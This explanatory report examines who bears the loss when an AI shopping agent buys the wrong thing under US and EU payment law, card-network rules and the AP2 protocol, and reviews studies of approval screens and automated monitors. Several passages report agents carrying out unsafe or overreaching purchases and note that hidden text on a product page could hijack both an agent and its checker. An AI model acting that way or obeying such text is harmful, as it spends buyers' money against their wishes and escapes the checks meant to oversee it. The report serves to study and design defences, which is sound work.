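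How much the buyer loses can depend on whether the payment was authorised. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles merchants' disputes, lists the limits for unauthorised debit payments. The buyer loses at most $50 if she reports the problem within two business days, and up to $500 if she reports it later. If she does not report it within 60 days of her statement, her liability for transfers after that deadline has no limit. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the bank can hold her liable for these amounts only if it gave her certain disclosures. None of these limits applies if the payment was authorised.

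FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law firm's analysis, describes a buyer whose agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Under the current reading of the law, she probably authorised the payment, so she has no right to dispute it as unauthorised. The firm attributes this gap to a law designed for two parties rather than to a deliberate policy.

### Credit cards in the US

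Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines authority more broadly. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorised only if the user lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own behaviour leads others to believe that the user has permission. Whether it exists in a given case depends on state law. Under the commentary, the cardholder is again liable when a helper exceeds the authority they were given.

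A federal appeals ruling by Judge Rogers (2004) concerned an employee who charged personal expenses to her company's American Express account. The company had paid the monthly bills without objecting, and the court held that these repeated payments gave the employee apparent authority for later charges, though not for the earliest ones. By the same logic, a buyer who pays her card bill for months without questioning her AI agent's purchases may find it harder to deny the agent's authority later.

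Regulation Z caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Its commentary reduces that to zero if someone without authority orders online using only the card details, because nobody presented the card itself. So a buyer who disputes an agent's online order as unauthorised will usually owe the full price if the agent had authority and nothing if it didn't.

Credit cards also give her a remedy for problems with the goods. If she tries in good faith to settle a dispute with the shop and fails, she can raise her claim against the card issuer and withhold what she still owes for the purchase. The purchase must normally cost more than $50 and have taken place in her state or within 100 miles of her address, and state law decides where an online order takes place. But she can only raise claims she already has against the shop, and she may have none if it sent exactly the shoes that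 the agent ordered.

### A contract that no person reviewed

The buyer might argue instead that she never agreed to buy the shoes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, makes this hard to argue. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing its actions, and it allows such agents to form contracts even if no human saw the terms. Its drafters anticipated in their comments that AI might one day let these programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

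Under the Act, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the result if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must promptly report the error and return what they received, and they must not have benefited from it. The drafters' comments suggest a confirmation screen as one way to provide that chance. A buyer who taps through such a screen can therefore lose this remedy, even if the screen didn't help her notice the mistake.

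The remedy also fits shopping agents poorly. It covers a person's own mistake, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a shop's automated order form. When a buyer's agent picks the wrong shoes, the error is on the buyer's side of the deal, but the buyer didn't make it herself.

### Consent in the EU

Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. For most online payments, the bank must also authenticate her with a code tied to the exact amount and payee. A direct purchase can meet this requirement, and Visa's European pilots used passkeys to meet it.

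An autonomous purchase is harder, because the buyer may sign her limits before anyone knows the price or the shop. The agent can bring her back to authenticate the payment, which defeats the purpose of letting it buy alone. Otherwise the payment needs an exemption. The exemptions for small payments and trusted payees would cover some household orders. The one for low-risk payments goes further, but its ceiling depends on the payment provider's fraud rate for online card payments:

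| Highest fraud rate allowed | Largest exempt payment |
|---|---|
| 0.13% | €100 |
| 0.06% | €250 |
| 0.01% | €500 |

An €86 pair of shoes could pass under any of these rates, but a €900 laptop could not pass under any.

Another possibility is to treat the purchase as a merchant-initiated payment, like a subscription charge. The buyer authenticates once, when she sets up the arrangement, and the merchant can then charge her without repeating the check. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that an agent may choose a shop the buyer has never used, in which case there is no earlier authenticated payment to rely on. It concludes that an agent's purchase fits neither of the card networks' two categories, cardholder-initiated and merchant-initiated payments.

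If a buyer's bank didn't require strong authentication, she bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. A bank that lets agents' payments through without this check therefore takes on more of the risk.

PSD2 also has a refund rule that is well suited to advance permission. If a merchant initiates a payment and the buyer's authorisation didn't state the exact amount, she has eight weeks to ask for a refund of a charge higher than she could reasonably have expected. The rule doesn't help her if the agent bought the wrong shoes at a normal price.

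The EU is replacing most of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, but the new rules have a transition period, so PSD2 still governs purchases made in 2026. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal would let people reclaim merchant-initiated payments on the same terms as direct debits, which they can generally reclaim within eight weeks without giving a reason. This would give buyers a strong remedy if an agent's purchase counted as merchant-initiated.

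### What regulators and courts said in 2026

The Commission proposed rules specifically for shopping agents on 11 November 2026, in its Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would require the agent's provider to let the buyer choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet her criteria, or none. If the provider earns money for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose this and get her confirmation whatever setting she had chosen. Using an agent would not waive her consumer rights. The proposal leaves the validity of the contract to national law. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text.

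The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published in March 2026, tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use to deal with customers does something illegal. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that the CMA holds a business responsible for an agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop whose sales agent misdescribes a pair of shoes therefore can't blame its software supplier. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* reports the CMA's general position that consumer law applies whether or not a human makes the decision. This protection is less help to a buyer whose own agent misread her request and ordered from a shop that did nothing wrong.

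In July, the Treasury asked whether the UK's rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and by mid-November the Treasury had not published its response, according to Chargeflow. Current UK law allows someone else to start a payment on the payer's behalf, so a dispute is likely to be about whether the payer's consent covered the particular purchase.

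US regulators have mostly relied on existing law. In November, Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents and warned companies not to use agents to escape blame.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that in August a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose shopping agent operated inside customers' Amazon accounts. The case was about whether the agent could operate there, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

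### Four wrong purchases

These are the likely results if a buyer disputes each of four purchases. The middle two are uncertain because the rules were written for human helpers.

| What went wrong | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer approved blue shoes without reading, although she had asked for red | Authorised. She pays unless the shop accepts returns | Authorised, but she can usually return the shoes within 14 days |
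| The agent booked a useless flight within her limits | Probably authorised. She pays, but may have a claim against the agent's company | Much the same, because the 14-day right doesn't cover flights |
| The agent spent 250 under a limit of 200 | Probably authorised, because she gave the agent access | Probably unauthorised, because her consent stopped at 200. The bank refunds her |
| The shop sent boots instead of the shoes in the cart | The shop owes her a remedy, and a credit card holder can also go through the card issuer | The shop owes her a remedy |

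For the blue shoes, payments law leads to nearly the same result in the EU and the US, but consumer law doesn't. An EU buyer who returns them gets back the price and the standard delivery charge, and usually pays the return postage. US federal law gives buyers no general right to return an online order after a change of mind. An EU buyer might also argue that she was never bound, because the law requires an order button that makes the duty to pay clear, and her agent pressed it instead of her. It is unclear whether a court would accept this, especially if she approved the order on another screen.

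Goodwin gives the example of a useless flight. The ticket meets every condition the passenger set, but it leaves her only one hour between flights to clear customs and check her bags in again. She can argue that she obviously wanted a ticket she could use. The airline did nothing wrong, so the dispute is between her and the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects such cases to depend on what the customer told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

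The two systems differ most when an agent overspends. Under the US commentary, the buyer is liable until she withdraws the agent's permission. Her best argument may be that a spending limit the bank received in advance was already notice that the agent could spend no more, but the commentary doesn't address this. Under PSD2, consent to pay €200 doesn't naturally extend to €250, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank could object that the buyer had agreed to let the agent consent for her. The networks' controls should block most of these payments before a dispute arises.

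If a shop sends the wrong item, a signed cart is the buyer's best evidence of what the shop promised. A US buyer who paid by debit card has to rely on the shop, the card network's dispute rules or a court, because Regulation E doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods.

### AP2's liability table names nobody

The first version of AP2 had a table meant to outline "how liability could be allocated". It described six kinds of dispute and the main evidence for each, but not who should pay, which AP2 left to the payment networks. According to the accompanying text, accountability should usually fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the agent only if one of its crucial decisions turned out to be wrong.

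The four cases fit the table unevenly:

| Case | Closest entry in AP2's first version | Evidence it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Blue shoes approved unread | Mispick, Approved by User | The signed cart, which shows the wrong item |
| Useless flight within the limits | None | None |
| Spending over the limit | Mispick, Unapproved by User | The difference between the Intent Mandate and the cart |
| Boots instead of shoes | Merchant Non-Fulfillment | The mandate and payment, with no valid proof of fulfilment |

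AP2 doesn't list the flight because its entry for unapproved mistakes covers only purchases that violate the signed mandate. FBT Gibbons expects that one of the most important areas of dispute will be purchases that follow the agent's rules but don't match what the buyer really expected. Comparing the signed documents can't resolve these disputes, because the documents agree with each other.

Version 0.2 of AP2 describes how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but it leaves how to resolve the dispute out of scope. This is sensible because a technical standard can't decide who owes whom money. It is harder to justify leaving out how long companies must keep the records and how anyone can get them. AP2 lists the agent, the merchant and the payment companies as possible sources of the documents, but not the buyer, so a buyer who blames her agent for a wrong order may have to ask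 the agent's company for the evidence.

### Visa's rule on responsibility

Visa added rules for agents' purchases on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). The main provision on liability makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's newsletter article *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*.

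The October edition kept the cardholder responsible, according to Chargeflow. It also requires the agent's provider to verify the cardholder's identity, obtain her consent, put an expiry date on her instructions and follow only the criteria she set. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. In the EU, a payer generally has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so the confirmation could become unavailable long before that deadline.

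Visa's rule doesn't override a consumer's legal rights. It can't cancel a refund that PSD2 guarantees or raise the liability limits in Regulation Z. But it can affect disputes that the law leaves open, and it gives banks and merchants a reason to reject the claim that "the agent did it". Banks may also receive more evidence from merchants, because in April Visa expanded a service that lets merchants send them details of suspicious transactions.

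Neither Visa nor Mastercard, the two largest card networks, has created a dispute category for agents' mistakes. Visa's rules add no special procedure, and TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* found no reason code for agents in Mastercard's May 2026 chargeback guide. The passenger with the useless ticket must claim either that she didn't authorise it, which Visa's rule contradicts, or that it wasn't as described, although the airline described it correctly. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the large payment processor Worldpay, also describes the split of liability between merchant, card issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond simple fraud.

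Buyers who can't find a suitable dispute category have an incentive to use the wrong one. Goodwin expects that some people who simply dislike the agent's choice will claim the goods were not as agreed. If the claim succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many chargebacks can be dropped by its payment processor. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the agent's company, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

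Some kinds of payment lack even these imperfect procedures. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons notes that x402 gives consumers no right to a chargeback, so a buyer whose agent pays this way depends on the seller's willingness to refund her.

### Whether a signature should settle the matter

Supporters of signed evidence can point to disputes in which one side is lying. AP2's first version lists "first-party misuse", in which a buyer orders something, receives it and then calls the payment fraudulent to get her money back. A signed cart protects an honest shop from this, and it protects an honest buyer from a shop that changes the price or the goods after she has agreed. Without a signature, each would have to rely on records that the other might have altered.

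A signed purchase mandate can hold an honest buyer to terms she never read. Experiments suggest that many people approve wrong requests, and the agent's company may have signed on her behalf. AP2's first version called its signed credentials "non-disputable". That is fair for the text they contain, but the buyer may still dispute whether the text matched her request and whether she should pay for the difference.

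Courts generally hold people to contracts they sign without reading. They have good reason to treat a buyer who approves an agent's order without reading it the same way, if the shop did nothing wrong. The shop can't know whether she read the confirmation screen, and she chose the agent. If she could cancel by saying she hadn't read the order, no shop could safely sell to an agent.

That reasoning is much weaker when the agent's company relies on her signature. The company's software chose the shoes, and the company may have designed the screen. It can reduce mistakes across millions of orders, while each buyer can only check her own. If a single tap always makes her bear the loss, the company has less reason to improve the software or the screen. Under a fairer rule, signing the cart would settle her dispute with the shop, but she could still bring a claim against the agent's company.

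Under such a rule, some buyers would falsely claim that they had asked for red shoes, and companies might respond by charging more or asking for more confirmations. The buyer's original request would be the best evidence against a false claim, but AP2 leaves it out of the signed record of a direct purchase to protect privacy. Often the agent's company also has the only record of what the agent saw. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe an agent that can't work out the full price on a resort's booking page. If it books anyway and goes over budget, the only record of the terms on the page at that moment is the agent's own. When the agent places the order, the company could give the buyer a copy of her request and of those terms, without sending either to the shop or the bank.

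## Ways to ask for approval so that errors are caught

A wrong order that the buyer stops before payment never becomes a dispute. An ordinary confirmation screen does little to help her catch one, but designers can change when she reviews purchases, what she sees, or which purchases she has to review.

Each of these designs has to work with users' limited attention. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 research papers, 21 AI agent products and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the products ask for approval while the agent works. They rate this as strong protection that demands a lot of effort from users, because a single coding task can produce dozens of prompts and turn people into "OK-button machines". Products usually reduce the prompts with an "always allow" button, but every click on it widens what the agent may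 do, and only two of the products let users narrow those permissions again.

The survey found no method that combined strong protection with little effort. The researchers judged protection and effort rather than measuring them. Many of the products are also coding tools, which ask for approval far more often than a shopping agent would.

### Approving a plan first

An agent can start by showing the buyer a plan that covers where it will look, what it will pay and what it will do if the buyer's size is out of stock. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could add, delete and split steps in an agent's plan before the agent carried it out. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than they reject single commands, which suggests that people find plans easier to object to.

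Wang and colleagues favour settling ambiguities at this stage because the user is already thinking about the task. They cite an experiment in which coding agents that could ask clarifying questions succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that couldn't.

Early checks can also save work. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people supervised simulated agents, checking either only at the end or also at points along the way. Those points came from a formula that balanced the seconds a check takes against the expected time to find and redo a mistake. The shopping agent had eight steps and an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so it would fill the cart correctly only about 34% of the time. Intermediate checks cut the average time for the shopping task from about 273 seconds to 225. Across all the tasks, they cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased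 it by 4.5% when the error came late.

Even after approving a plan, the user still needs to check the cart. *Plan-Then-Execute* warns that a language model's high-quality plan may still be wrong, and an agent can also depart from a correct one. In preliminary tests by Zhou and colleagues, an AI travel agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. Someone who had approved only the plan would have travelled on the wrong day. Checking both the plan and the result makes sense for a family holiday but is probably too much for a pair of shoes.

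### Asking only when a mistake would be expensive

A buyer could let her agent buy cheap, returnable things on its own and require it to ask before buying anything that costs more than $100 or can't be refunded. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. They found that software practitioners already do something similar. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

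The practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission prompt show whether the user can reverse the action and how, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if the action can't be reversed. On a shopping screen, this might read "free returns until 14 January" or "the airline will not refund this ticket". The researchers based the recommendation on what developers said about their own habits and didn't test such a prompt.

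In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play the part of a customer whose agent was about to buy clothes or book a hotel. For each case, they chose whether the agent should refrain from buying, ask first or buy automatically. They agreed most in cases about whether the customer could undo the purchase, and least in cases about price or taste. An assistant could therefore reasonably, by default, ask every buyer before making a non-refundable purchase, but each buyer should set her own price threshold for approval.

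Ordinary code should enforce these rules, because agents stop following them too easily. Shimizu and colleagues tested 16 AI models, which held back from buying non-refundable clothes in 92% of cases when told to be cautious, but in only 17% when told to just buy the best match.

A rule based on price and refunds misses some important mistakes. A returnable $4 snack that contains nuts could be dangerous for a child with a nut allergy. The rule also needs a running total, so that the agent can't avoid it by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

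### The request beside the cart

A confirmation screen could show what the buyer asked for next to what the agent found, and mark the differences. For a request for comfortable red running shoes in size 8 under $100, it might look like this:

| What she asked for | What is in the cart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | **Different** |
| Size 8 | Size 8 | Matches |
| Under $100 | $94 with delivery | Matches |
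| Comfortable | Reviews disagree | **Can't tell** |

The left column should use her exact words, since the agent could repeat its own misreading in a summary. The assistant can make the comparison without sending her request to the shop.

Khan and colleagues also propose separating firm requirements from preferences. In their example, a customer refuses animal products and likes Japanese-inspired tailoring. Avoiding animal products has to be a rule, because a jacket's beauty shouldn't make up for the wrong material, while the tailoring is a preference she can edit. They want the review screen to show what has changed since she saved her plan. Neither idea has been tested yet.

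When the approval screen marks differences in bold, a buyer who learns to read only the bold rows will overlook any mismatch that the software failed to mark. Sizes and prices are easy to compare, but a language model has to judge whether a shoe counts as "comfortable" or a shade as "red". So the screen needs a "can't tell" result to avoid presenting a guess as a match.

### Consequences in place of technical details

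A payment request might describe an order as "plan B, recurring, interval 1M". Writing "You will pay $12 every month until you cancel" instead gives the buyer the same facts in a form she can judge. The best evidence for this approach comes from the November 2026 experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which tested four screens, including the conventional prompt, on tasks involving email, documents and company purchasing.

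Each screen went to 20 of the 80 volunteers, who each decided on six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones. The first screen, the conventional prompt, gave only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact technical details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence, for example that the file going to the auditor was built from raw invoices.

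| Screen | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact technical details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Between the first screen and the last, refusals of unsafe requests rose by about 31 percentage points, while refusals of legitimate requests rose by about 6. So people were better at telling the two apart, not just refusing more often.

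Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Only the last two screens arranged the same facts differently, and the effect of that change is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People did decide about five seconds faster with it than with the log.

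Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the consequence screen worked no better than the log, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain. They also warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, so each statement should link to the record behind it.

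Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a much higher share than in normal shopping. Suppose one cart in 50 is wrong and people refuse carts at the same rates as in the study. Out of 1,000 carts, they would refuse about 15 of the 20 wrong ones with the consequence screen, compared with 9 with the short description. But they would also refuse about 139 good carts instead of 82. Another search is worth doing to avoid buying the wrong laptop, but annoying for dishwasher tablets. Buyers who rarely saw an error would probably refuse fewer carts, both good and wrong.

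### An automated check that refers doubtful carts

Software can check every cart and consult the buyer only when something seems wrong. Shimizu and colleagues tested a simple version of this, in which a separate, cheaper AI model read the product information before each purchase and judged whether it settled the buyer's main concern, such as whether a shoe would fit wide feet. If the information didn't settle the concern, the agent had to ask the buyer.

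This separate check caught every attempt by the 16 shopping models to buy something when the evidence was missing or contradictory. When each shopping model judged the evidence itself, only 60% of these attempts were caught, because some models rated poor evidence as good enough. When the agents had the most independence, the separate check produced 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 if the agents had asked every time. It sent back only 2% of the purchases that had good evidence.

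Real shops will be harder for the check, because the researchers created the gaps in the evidence themselves, which made them fairly clear. The check also looked only for those gaps, so it would let through a well-documented coat that the buyer couldn't return. Many people also want to be asked even when nothing is wrong. For purchases with a good match, good evidence, a normal price and free returns, 37 of the 63 human judgements were still that the agent should ask first or not buy at all.

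An approval check could learn which purchases each buyer would let the agent make automatically. Given 30 to 40 of a person's judgements, a small statistical model predicted these decisions with a median accuracy of 79%, though it needed separate training for clothing and hotels. Asking buyers to judge a few dozen sample carts in one sitting would give the software better information than their past approvals at checkout, because Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure.

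Buyers may approve a bad purchase even when it is referred to them. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the overreach that automated review referred to them. The share of bad purchases stopped is roughly the share referred multiplied by the share of those that the buyer refuses. Hossain and colleagues built an automated monitor that flagged 89% of violations. If people then refused 76% of the flagged requests, as they did with the best of the four screens, about 68% of violations would be stopped.

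Blocking the violations worked better. When the monitor stopped every request that it flagged or couldn't assess, one agent carried out 6 unsafe actions in 120 runs instead of 52, and another carried out 7 instead of 58. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software handle the clear cases and people the uncertain ones. In shopping, the check could send an agent back for size 10.5 without asking the buyer, and consult her only about doubts it can't settle. The request should name the doubt ("reviews disagree about the width") so she knows what to check.

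Some errors will get past any such check. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can't supply context the user never gave, such as that she already owns a similar coat. They also warn that hidden text that can hijack the agent might also hijack the model that checks it. A separate checker lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, since both models read the same product page.

### Who should run the check

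The separate model in the shopping experiment was technically independent, but the same company could own both models. That is a problem if the company earns money when the purchase goes through. EcomCrew's *Amazon's Rufus Can Now Buy Things for You*, written for online sellers, credits Amazon's assistant with nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales in 2025. A company in that position can weaken the check without cheating, by adjusting the threshold until fewer customers drop out and describing the change as a reduction in friction.

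The alternatives have problems too. A bank or card network usually can't see the goods or the original request, and networks also earn money from payments. An independent service paid by the buyer would have the best incentives, but she would have to share her requests and carts with another company. A check on her own phone would keep this information private, though it might have to use a weaker model.

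The assistant's company is the most practical choice to check the cart against the request because it already has both, as long as someone else measures how well the check works. An outside tester could place wrong carts in test accounts and publish how many the check stopped and how many good carts it held up. The company should also pay the return costs when its agent buys something that contradicts the request, which would give it a reason to catch the error first. The check should follow Khan and colleagues' principle that commercial value can't make up for a failed requirement. For sales that earn the provider money, the European Commission's proposal would go further by requiring the buyer's confirmation every time.

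### A cancellation window

A cancellation window, like the 24 hours that Amazon's Auto Buy allows, lets the buyer check the order after the purchase instead of before it. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, so that the user can cancel the action before it runs or undo it afterwards. Buyers who are happy with the order don't have to do anything in either case, so these designs tire them the least.

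A notice that lets the buyer cancel an order before a deadline protects her only if she sees it in time and spots the mistake, because the order stands if she does nothing. If she opens 60% of the notices before the deadline and catches 60% of the errors in those, she stops 36% of the wrong orders. These figures are invented, but a company with such a feature could easily measure the real ones.

The design suits refundable household goods best, because a shop can hold the parcel for a day at little cost. The notice should be as informative as a confirmation screen, showing the item, the total, the original request and a one-tap cancel button.

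### Forty purchases in a month

Several of these designs work well together. Imagine a household whose agent makes 40 purchases a month: 28 small ones that the shops will refund, 9 ordinary ones, and 3 large ones such as a flight, a laptop and a washing machine. Confirming each for 20 seconds takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds. The household could instead let the agent make the small purchases under an open mandate with tight limits, and review them together once a week:

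| Purchases | Confirming every purchase | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 28 small, refundable | 9 min 20 s | 4 min (four weekly reviews of one minute) |
| 9 ordinary | 3 min | 3 min (20 seconds each) |
| 3 large | 1 min | 6 min (two minutes each) |
| **Total** | **13 min 20 s** | **13 min** |

The total is almost the same, but the large purchases get six times as much attention. The number of interruptions also falls from 40 to 16.

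In exchange, the household gives up the chance to refuse a small order before paying for it. By the time of the review, someone may have opened the wrong coffee, and returning a $6 item may be more trouble than it is worth. A 24-hour cancellation window would hardly help, since only about one order in seven could still be cancelled on the day of the review. An agent that misunderstood a request could also repeat the mistake for a week. With less than nine seconds to review each order, the household could easily start approving orders without checking them.

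Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much more a large mistake costs. Suppose all three kinds of purchase are equally likely to be wrong, a 20-second check catches half the errors, and a two-minute check catches 80%. The mixed scheme then catches an extra 30% of the errors in 3 large purchases, but lets through the half of the errors in 28 small ones that the buyer would have stopped. It comes out ahead if:

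3 × 30% × cost of a large error > 28 × 50% × cost of a small error

The scheme therefore pays off only if a large error costs at least about 16 times as much as a small one. If a wrong small order costs $5 in postage and trouble, a wrong large order has to cost more than about $78. A non-refundable flight on the wrong day would easily cost that much, but a washing machine that the shop collects for free might not.

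The weakest assumption is that a buyer catches more errors in two minutes of checking than in 20 seconds. In the study of approval screens, people who took longer also had more to read, so the extra time alone may not have helped them. The two minutes are more likely to help if the screen gives the buyer something to do, such as comparing the laptop with her original request, reading the return terms, and looking at two alternatives the agent rejected.
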